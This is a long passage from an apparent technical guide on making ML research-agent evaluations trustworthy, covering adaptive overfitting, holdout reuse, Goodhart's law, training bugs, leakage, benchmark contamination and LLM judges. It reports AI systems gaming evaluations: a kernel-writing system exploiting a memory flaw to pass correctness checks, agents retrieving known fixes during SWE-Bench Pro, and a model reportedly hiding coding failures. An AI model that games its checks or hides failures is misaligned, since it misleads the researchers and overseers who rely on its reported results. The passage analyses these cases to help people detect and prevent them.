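Rerunning the best-scoring change with new seeds reduces the effect of randomness in training, but every rerun still uses the same held-out items. A change that happens to suit those items will score well with every seed and then do worse on new ones. One such change does little harm, but a search that tests on the same items hundreds of times, using each score to choose the next experiment, can accumulate many of them. The resulting gains on the held-out set do not carry over to new data, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

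### When scores start to shape the choices

Suppose a test marks each of n items right or wrong, and a team scores k models that it chose before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its true value, limits how wrong the scores can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the limit this way:

probability that any score is off by more than e ≤ 2k × exp(−2e²n)

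A score's error is the difference between the model's result on these n items and its result on an unlimited supply of similar ones. With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, the right-hand side falls to 5% when e is 2.3 percentage points, so the team can be 95% confident that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million. If the choices of models are fixed in advance, the margin grows very slowly as more models are tested.

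The guarantee fails once a model depends on earlier scores, and Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how. Suppose the 10,000 items are yes-or-no questions and an attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. About half of the lists score above 50% by luck, at 50.4% on average. The attacker keeps those lists and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The resulting list will score about 57% on this test but would score 50% on new questions. The scores of the 1,000 random lists were all accurate to within the promised margin, but the score of the final list, which was built using those scores, is off by 7 points.

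The bound breaks because it has to cover every model that the process could have produced, including those the team never tested. With a fixed list of 1,000 models there are 1,000 possibilities. If the scores steer the search, each different set of scores could have led to a different final model, and the bound has to count them all. If M is the number of possibilities, the error that the team can rule out with 95% confidence is:

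e = √(ln(2M ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

For a test of 10,000 items, this gives:

| How the team uses the test | Possible final models (M) | Guaranteed error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen in advance | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 models, chosen in advance | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 50 adaptive rounds that reveal only "better" or "not better", with at most seven "better" | 16 million | 3.2 |
| 1,000 such rounds with no limit on "better" | about 2^1,000 | 19 |
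| 1,000 adaptive rounds that reveal the exact score | about 10,000^1,000 | 68 |

The mathematics behind the last row can no longer rule out a very large error, but it does not predict one of 68 points. As the middle rows suggest, one remedy is to reveal less with each answer.

### Rationing the answers

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They proved that analysts can accurately answer a huge number of adaptive questions from one dataset, but their most powerful method needs too much computation to be practical.

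A year later, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offered a simpler method and an experiment that shows why researchers need one. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept the 500 strongest and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. Unlike the attacker above, this analyst followed a common and apparently careful procedure.

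Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. Whenever the analyst asks for a score, the program does the following:

1. It computes the score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with a little random noise added, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
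4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, an analyst whose results hold up learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If the results don't hold up, the noise hides the effect of any single item. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, and the analyst still found a good classifier when the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the label.

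Thresholdout suits models whose training scores are informative. If a large network has memorised its training set, the gap between its training and held-out scores would exceed the threshold on every question and soon exhaust the budget. But the proof doesn't require the reference score to come from the training set, so a team could use a second held-out set instead.

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for competitions. If a submission beats the best earlier score by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor learns only that the change did not help enough. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin to the standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. The worst possible error then grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas under the usual system it grows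 with the square root of that number.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system, with a few entries in the top ten moving by a place or two. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets competitors overfit the Ladder severely when the test is small.

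### Why old benchmarks have lasted

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether heavy reuse had made a benchmark unreliable, as this theory suggests. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, they built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. The newer models lost less than the older ones, though adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more, since they were developed after more years of testing against the old set.

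*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same group, repeated the exercise on a much larger image collection. Accuracy fell again. The researchers think this was because the new images were slightly harder. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, and the models kept almost exactly the same order, which matters more than their exact accuracy when using a benchmark to choose between them.

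Kaggle scores submissions on a public leaderboard during a competition and decides the winners on a private one, which uses different items and stays hidden until the end. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two leaderboards in more than 100 competitions in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026).

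There are exceptions, such as a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the final one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had been "adjusting parameters in a semi-automatic fashion" to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots other competitions in which the public and private scores were far apart.

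Researchers have suggested several reasons why overfitting is usually mild. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 1,000 of them gives fewer than 1,000 independent chances to overfit. People also tend to choose from a small set of familiar designs. And Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand. None of these conditions is guaranteed in an automated search. A research agent's work is closer to the Higgs team's semi-automatic tuning.

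### What happens when agents do the searching

*MLE-bench* (2024) enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions and awards medals by comparing their scores with the private leaderboard. An agent typically tries many solutions, scores them on validation data and submits the best. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Edan Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the submission by its test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had found better solutions than the ones they submitted. This gain is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also picks solutions that scored well on the test items by luck.

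Earlier agents had also got worse when they ran for longer, and researchers blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the validation scores themselves were unreliable, because the agents split the data afresh for each solution and computed their own scores. Their agent, AIRA2, works under stricter rules:

- The researchers split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission.
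- The agent never sees the labels in either 10% share.
- A separate program computes every score, and the agent sees only the result on the search set.

With these rules, AIRA2 outranked an average of 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. Without them, it outranked 56.8% and then 56.3%, so two more days did not improve its result. The paper's text gives slightly smaller benefits than its table of results. The ablation removed all the rules together, so it does not show how much each one helped.

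Another comparison suggests that the separate selection set mattered least. Choosing the submission by the search set, which the agent had optimised against for days, worked nearly as well as choosing it by the untouched one. Test performance kept rising throughout. The researchers conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. They add that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computation.

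A score that an agent computes for itself can be badly wrong. In one example, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a user would prefer, or whether the user would call it a tie. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would never have replaced the solution, because no other could score better.

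### Testing a strategy by shortening it

Bertran and colleagues looked for a way to detect overfitting in agents without a fresh test set. They reasoned that a good training recipe is short. A competent engineer could rebuild a model from a description like "a 12-layer model with this optimizer and this batch size", but describing the quirks of 5,000 particular validation items would take far more words.

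In one experiment, a Claude agent, the explorer, improved a model using validation scores. Another agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only the prompt, the starter code and the training data, and tried to match the result. Across eight datasets, reproducers with 32 tokens came within 5% of the explorer, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. One strategy for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight, when the prompt no longer had room for details such as the batch size.

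The explorers in that experiment had not overfitted, so the researchers then tried to induce overfitting. They gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64.

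This method is a promising but coarse way to detect overfitting. The agents were cheating openly, often by training on the validation items, and the gaps to be detected were 5% to 10%. Karpathy's overnight run gained just under 3%, so overfitting on that scale could go unnoticed. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a test of 10,000 items, the formula above allows an error of 13 points for a 32-token prompt.

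In a separate experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far, a stricter form of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that saw exact scores. Withholding exact scores may therefore do little harm to an agent's results, and it gives the team a much stronger guarantee.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Adaptive overfitting is one case of a wider problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018):

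- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses favourable noise. The leader of a public leaderboard usually owes part of its lead to luck, and its private score tends to be lower.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Training a chatbot against a reward model improves its answers at first, but if training goes on for long enough, the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe this as the field's "Goodhart curve".
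- Causal: the measure and the goal rise together because something else drives both, so pushing the measure directly does not move the goal. Better general training raises a model's scores on equations and on everything else, but drilling it on equations may raise only the equation score.
- Adversarial: someone with a different aim learns what the measure is and exploits it. A developer may submit many versions of a model to a leaderboard and publish only the best score, and a research agent may tamper with its own test.

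*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented selective submission of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many versions privately and make only their chosen one public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. With a standard error of 5 rating points, this adds about 10 points without any improvement in the model. A leaderboard can remove this bias by rating the chosen version again on new votes.

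### A search that stopped trusting its own metric

The causal form is hard to spot during a search because the metric keeps improving. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that detected it. The system post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a public logic-puzzle contest, with no human involvement between initial setup and final submission. In each of four rounds, eight agents trained and tested their own variants. Another agent then read a summary of the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

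| Round | Development score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds the development and leaderboard scores rose together. In round 3 the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, and raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score jumped, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Another variant, trained with less weight on equation puzzles, scored lower on them but no lower on the leaderboard, so equations were not holding the model back. For round 4 the system asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The final model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries, 0.01 behind the leader's 0.87.

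Shi and colleagues regard the change of strategy as a discovery, and Chen and colleagues call it an autonomous system correcting its own improvement signal. Some of the credit belongs to the people who set up the system, because they gave it fixed rules that the leaderboard outranked the development score and that a gap between the two was a warning. The system worked out when the gap had opened, which puzzles were responsible and what to try next. The evidence that the new strategy helped is one further point on the leaderboard, and nobody has repeated the campaign.

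The leaderboard score acted as a second development metric, because the system read it after every round and changed its plans in response. Four rounds were probably too few to do much damage, but only a score that the system had never consulted could confirm that. Even that comparison could not show that the external score is the wrong goal.

### Separate sets for searching, choosing and reporting

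A team can avoid most of these problems by dividing its held-out data into three sets. It can use the development set any number of times during the search, the selection set to choose which changes to keep, and the final set to measure the score it reports. Suppose each set has 10,000 items, and an agent tries 700 changes on the development set, then tests the best 20 on the selection set in a single batch. The 700 adaptive choices do not make the selection scores less reliable, because none of them depended on the selection set. By the bound for fixed choices, all 20 selection scores are within 1.8 points of their true values, and the single final score is within 1.4.

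*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes an agent, Arbor, that searches on development data and adopts a change only if it also improves the score on a held-out set. Arbor uses the same held-out set for the final validation, so its reported scores may be slightly too high. A third set, used only for the final validation, would prevent this.

The full procedure has six steps:

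1. Split the data once, before the search begins. Keep related items together, such as questions about the same passage, so that none of the sets contains near-copies of items in another.
2. Score every candidate with a program that the agent can't edit, and keep the labels of all three sets out of its reach. Return a rounded development score, or only whether the candidate beat the best so far.
3. Decide in advance how often to consult the selection set and how many candidates to send each time. Require a margin, tell the agent only which candidates passed, and log every use.
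4. After each round, compare the gains on the two sets. If the development score keeps rising while the selection score stays flat, as the two scores did in round 3 of the Amazon system, stop rewarding development gains and find out which items produced them.
5. Score the chosen model on the final set once, and report the result along with the number of candidates the search tried.
6. If the final result prompts another round of changes, treat the final set as a selection set from then on and collect a new one. For a language model, text published after the search began is a convenient source.

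## Checking that the number was computed correctly

An error in the program that computes a score can make the score wrong even when researchers use separate held-out sets to avoid overusing the same data and repeat runs to reduce the effect of chance.

A machine learning program with a bug often runs to the end and prints a plausible number. Training adjusts the model to reduce whatever loss the code computes, so the model can partly compensate for bugs in the surrounding code. If a bug hid a tenth of every passage from a language model, the loss would still fall, but more slowly, and the team would probably blame the idea being tested.

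Silent faults come in three kinds: bugs, which are mistakes in the code; leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model through the experiment's setup; and contamination, in which test items appear in the training data.

### Bugs that leave a believable score

Large batches need a lot of memory, so many training programs split a batch into mini-batches, compute the adjustments for each, and add them up before changing the model. This technique, gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) showed that it did not in widely used training code.

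The correct loss for a batch is the total loss over all its tokens divided by the number of tokens. The faulty code instead averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose a batch consists of two mini-batches:

| Mini-batch | Tokens | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 100 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Long replies | 900 | 2.0 | 1,800 |

The correct loss is 2,100 ÷ 1,000 = 2.1, but the faulty code reports (3.0 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 2.5. The faulty code also trains the model wrongly, because each token in the short replies counts nine times as much as each token in the long ones. A loss of 2.5 doesn't look suspicious, and it still falls during training.

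The Hans found the fault by comparing runs that should have had the same loss. They kept the effective batch size at 16 and processed it in mini-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. The loss was higher when the program accumulated more mini-batches. Rounding error was a popular explanation, but more precise arithmetic had not helped. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the curves coincided, which showed that the division caused the error. The fix is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide by that total.

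They also give a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but it assumes every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the short replies in the example had an average loss of 2.0 and the long ones 3.0, the faulty code would report 2.5 when the correct loss was 2.9. The bug can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

Another developer had described the error in 2021, three years before the fix, and it can still occur with some custom loss functions. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the company's training library now divides the loss by the number of target tokens across all the mini-batches, but it does this for a custom loss function only if the function accepts that number as an input. Otherwise the library divides by the number of mini-batches, as it did before the fix.

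Other bugs do not visibly affect the loss. AI Engineer's account of a 2024 talk by Han describes one involving padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. Training code normally skips the filler when it computes the loss. If the filler has the same ID as the token that marks the end of a text, the code skips both, and the model gets no training in when to stop. The fault appears only when the model generates text and runs on past the end of its answer.

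### A hundredfold speed-up that was not there

A bug in the evaluation code can be worse than one in the training code, because a search will find and exploit it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out individual operations on Nvidia GPUs. The system kept the fastest kernels and built on them. Sakana claimed they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, the standard machine learning library.

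Outside testers could not reproduce the 10-100× speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". The company then admitted that its system had sometimes exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation program to escape the correctness check, as Halfacree reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford developers of the benchmark that Sakana used, explains how such an exploit can work. The evaluation code reads a kernel's output from the same region of memory that holds the reference answer. A kernel that does nothing is extremely fast, and it passes the check because it leaves the reference answer in place.

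Some of the benchmark's tasks were also too easy to fake. One kind asked for the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. That average is the same for every input, so a kernel can return it without computing anything. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-examined 200 tasks for Sakana in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* and found false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Their improved system's average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks but only 1.49 times without the flawed ones.

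A calculation could have ruled out many of the false results. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch needed 1 millisecond, no kernel could be more than about seven times as fast, and a claimed 100-fold speedup would have to be false.

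The faulty results also took up other researchers' time. A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to take the fastest kernel marked correct, check it for cheating, and move on to the next fastest if it failed.

### Leakage from the test into the model

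Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected cases of leakage from across the sciences for *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They found it in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers, and their running list later grew to 30 fields and 648 papers. Four of the types they describe matter most here:

- Preprocessing that uses test data. A team picks the most informative of 10,000 measurements, or fills in missing values, before it splits the data, so both steps draw on the test set. The simulated analyst in Dwork's experiment did something similar and scored 63% on data with random labels.
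- Duplicates. The same item lands in both the training set and the test set. If a tenth of the test items have copies in training and the model's true accuracy is 80%, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.
- Features that would not be available in use. A model that predicts who has high blood pressure may receive a list of each patient's medicines, including blood pressure drugs. It will score very well and be useless for patients whom no doctor has diagnosed yet.
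- Splits that ignore time. A model that forecasts sales may train on Monday and Wednesday and take its test on Tuesday. Filling a gap between two known days is much easier than predicting next month.

Leakage usually produces a score that seems too good for the problem and then drops on data collected later. Rerunning the experiment with new seeds does not reveal it, because every run has the same leak. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers reporting that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better.

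### Contamination in numbers

A language model trains on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. If a model has memorised a share m of the items and solves a share s of the others by skill, its score is:

score = m + (1 − m) × s

A model that has a true skill of 50% and has memorised 20% of the items scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. It would beat a better model that has a true skill of 55% but has memorised only 5% of the items, which would score about 57%.

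The formula assumes that the memorised items are as hard as the rest. If the model could have solved all of them anyway, memorising them leaves the score at 50%. If it could have solved none of them, the score rises to 70%.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A model receives a bug report from an open-source project and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published this human-checked version of SWE-bench in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for two reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

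One problem was that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. In one, the tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. If nobody could solve the faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

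The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they should not have known. Every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its line numbers when given only a task's ID.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix also knows the requirements that the bug report leaves out, so memorisation raises scores most on tasks with such omissions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned the release in which the project had introduced an unstated parameter.

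### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder set built similarly from project histories. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

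Another weakness of SWE-Bench Pro was that agents could look up the answers during the test. Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had an agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's own version history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

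The 63% overstates how much copying raised the score. It corresponds to about 55 of the 87 points, but blocking the copying lowered the score by only 14. The model could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point, so the problem grew as models became better at finding things.

OpenAI has not named another replacement. Artificial Analysis had already switched its coding index to a benchmark called DeepSWE in June. The switch raised OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its headline results.

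Companies also report scores on private benchmarks, which Jain prefers because they are much harder to contaminate. But Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody outside the company can check these scores. He proposes publishing every score with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, and what they did to limit leakage. OpenAI published its findings on both SWE-bench sets without the labels for each task. A team that builds a private benchmark for its own research avoids most contamination, but has to do all the checking itself.

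### Six checks, in order

The following checks start with the cheapest. None of them catches everything.

1. Overfit one batch. Train the model on about eight examples until it has memorised them. The loss should fall almost to zero within minutes. If it does not, the labels may be out of line with the inputs, or some layer may not be receiving adjustments. The starting loss is informative too: an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens should begin near ln 50,000, or 10.8. This check would miss the gradient-accumulation bug, because a wrongly weighted loss also falls to zero.
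2. Shuffle the labels. Assign the labels to the examples at random, before any preprocessing, and run the whole pipeline. With ten equally common classes, the test score should be about 10%. A higher score means that the preprocessing has used the test labels or that the scoring program is broken. The check misses duplicates and illegitimate features, because shuffling also destroys the link that makes them useful.
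3. Reproduce a known result. Before the Center for AI Safety tested other models on SWE-Bench Pro, it reproduced OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. This catches differences in setup, such as a wrong prompt or time limit. It misses any fault that the original experiment shares, so the team should also compare runs that ought to match, as the Hans did.
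4. Rewrite the scorer independently. Someone who has not seen the scoring program writes another from its description, and both score the same outputs. The team should include answers that are deliberately wrong or empty. A kernel that computes nothing would have exposed the flaw in the kernel evaluation at once.
5. Search for overlaps. A program looks for long identical passages, such as 50 characters in a row, that appear in both the training data and the test. This catches duplicates and copied benchmark questions but misses paraphrases and translations. A team that uses another company's model cannot search its training data and has to question the model instead, as OpenAI did.
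6. Use data newer than the model. Items written after the training data ended cannot be in it. If the score falls much further on new items than it does for models that never saw the old ones, contamination is the likely reason. A drop alone proves little, since the new items may simply be harder. An agent with internet access can also look up new answers, so the team has to control what it can reach.

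### How well agents find the faults

Agents have become useful for auditing other people's benchmarks. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Codex agents then ran the tests and studied the code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the review with agents found it in 4.1%. So the agents missed more of the faults that raise scores, unlike overly strict tests, which lower them. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

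Lange and colleagues tested language models as checkers of CUDA kernels. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the checkers classified 82% correctly for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors. Each figure has a standard error of seven or eight points. A checker this accurate saves time on compiling bad kernels, but it cannot stop a search that keeps the fastest result from choosing a faulty kernel. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 kernels are faulty and a checker classifies 80% of both the faulty and the correct ones correctly. It lets through 760 correct kernels and 10 faulty ones. If the faulty kernels appear 50 times as fast as PyTorch and the correct ones at most three times as fast, the 10 faulty kernels rank first.

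Evidence about agents' own work is less encouraging. The agent that reported a perfect loss of 0.0 had written the faulty scoring code itself. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, November 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's own tests found the new model twice as likely to hide coding failures, though the baseline is unclear. Jain's auditor worked under better conditions because it was separate from the model it judged and did not know which attempts had passed.

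People also look harder for errors when a result disappoints them, though they sometimes question one that seems too good. An automated loop is worse at catching errors because it has no expected result to compare a score with unless someone programs one in. It discards a good idea if a bug lowers the score, and it keeps a bug that raises the score and compares every later experiment with the inflated result.

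A team can build that suspicion into the loop. The six checks can run as fixed programs that the agent cannot edit, both before the search starts and whenever the agent changes the data or the scoring. An unusually large gain can stop the search until a separate auditor inspects it. For example, a single change that gained as much as Karpathy's whole overnight run would deserve an inspection. The team can also plant known faults, such as a kernel that does nothing, and count how many the auditor catches.

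Some of this checking still needs people, which weakens the premise that the number is easy to get. The SWE-Bench Pro audit took at least 1,430 individual reviews by experienced engineers. If each review took half an hour, the audit needed more than 700 hours to check whether one benchmark's scores could be trusted.

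## Using a language model as the judge

The checks described so far work when a program can compare an answer with a key, run tests on it or time it. Much of what post-training is meant to improve, such as helpfulness and tone, has no answer key.

Tests with answer keys can miss the difference between a good assistant and a bad one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred chat models to the base models they were built from, while scores on benchmarks such as MMLU hardly differed between the two. Asking people to compare answers is slow, and experts who graded professional work for *GDPval* (2025) took more than an hour per comparison. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could make the comparisons instead.

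### Set-ups and their costs

Teams use four main set-ups:

- Pairwise comparison: the judge reads a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Small differences are easier to spot side by side, but ten models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950, so many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline.
- Rubric grading: the judge checks one answer against written criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries this way. The median answer had 12 criteria and each took a separate request, which made 41,180 requests in all. Someone also has to write the criteria.
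- Reference-guided grading: the judge also gets a correct solution. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on mathematics answers, it passed wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.
- Reward model: developers replace a language model's text output with a single score and train it on people's choices between answers. Collecting the choices is expensive, but scoring an answer then takes one quick pass, which suits reinforcement learning.

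A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that 1,000 pairwise judgments cost between 2 and 20 cents with typed decision models, $2.59 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, comparing two versions of a model on 800 questions, with the answers shown in both orders, costs about $4.

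### How often judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues found that, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. *MindTailor* (2026), which uses their results for comparison, reports human agreement as 81% without ties and 63% with them. Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. On the difficult pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), where one answer is objectively better, a GPT-4o judge picked the right one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

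Current judges do well when the criteria are clear. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers into three categories for *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), and its labels matched human annotators' 90% to 93% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a judge marked professional work against pass-or-fail criteria. It agreed with experts on 96.2% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

Some of that agreement is chance. Both the judge and the experts passed about 70% of the criteria, and two raters who passed 70% at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

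kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For *MKA*, the agreement corrected for chance is (0.962 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576), or 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

On tasks that need more judgment, people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with experts in 66% of comparisons, and experts agreed with each other in 71%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of cases in a medical benchmark they helped to grade. This disagreement probably explains most of the automated grader's errors.

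An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers that the stricter clinician failed, and failed only one that the clinician passed. The other three judges were also lenient, and combining judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. The automatic grader in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) was on average 6.4 percentage points more generous than human graders.

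Judges that agree with each other may share a bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed on how comprehensive an answer was far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). That average is itself an unreliable reference because the annotators agreed so little.

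Researchers mostly need judges for text that models wrote, and judges can agree less with experts on such text. *BenGER* (2026) studied solutions to German legal problems. The judge's assessments of whether the result was correct had a correlation with the experts' of 0.76 for solutions by people and 0.62 for solutions by language models.

### Length, and a correction for it

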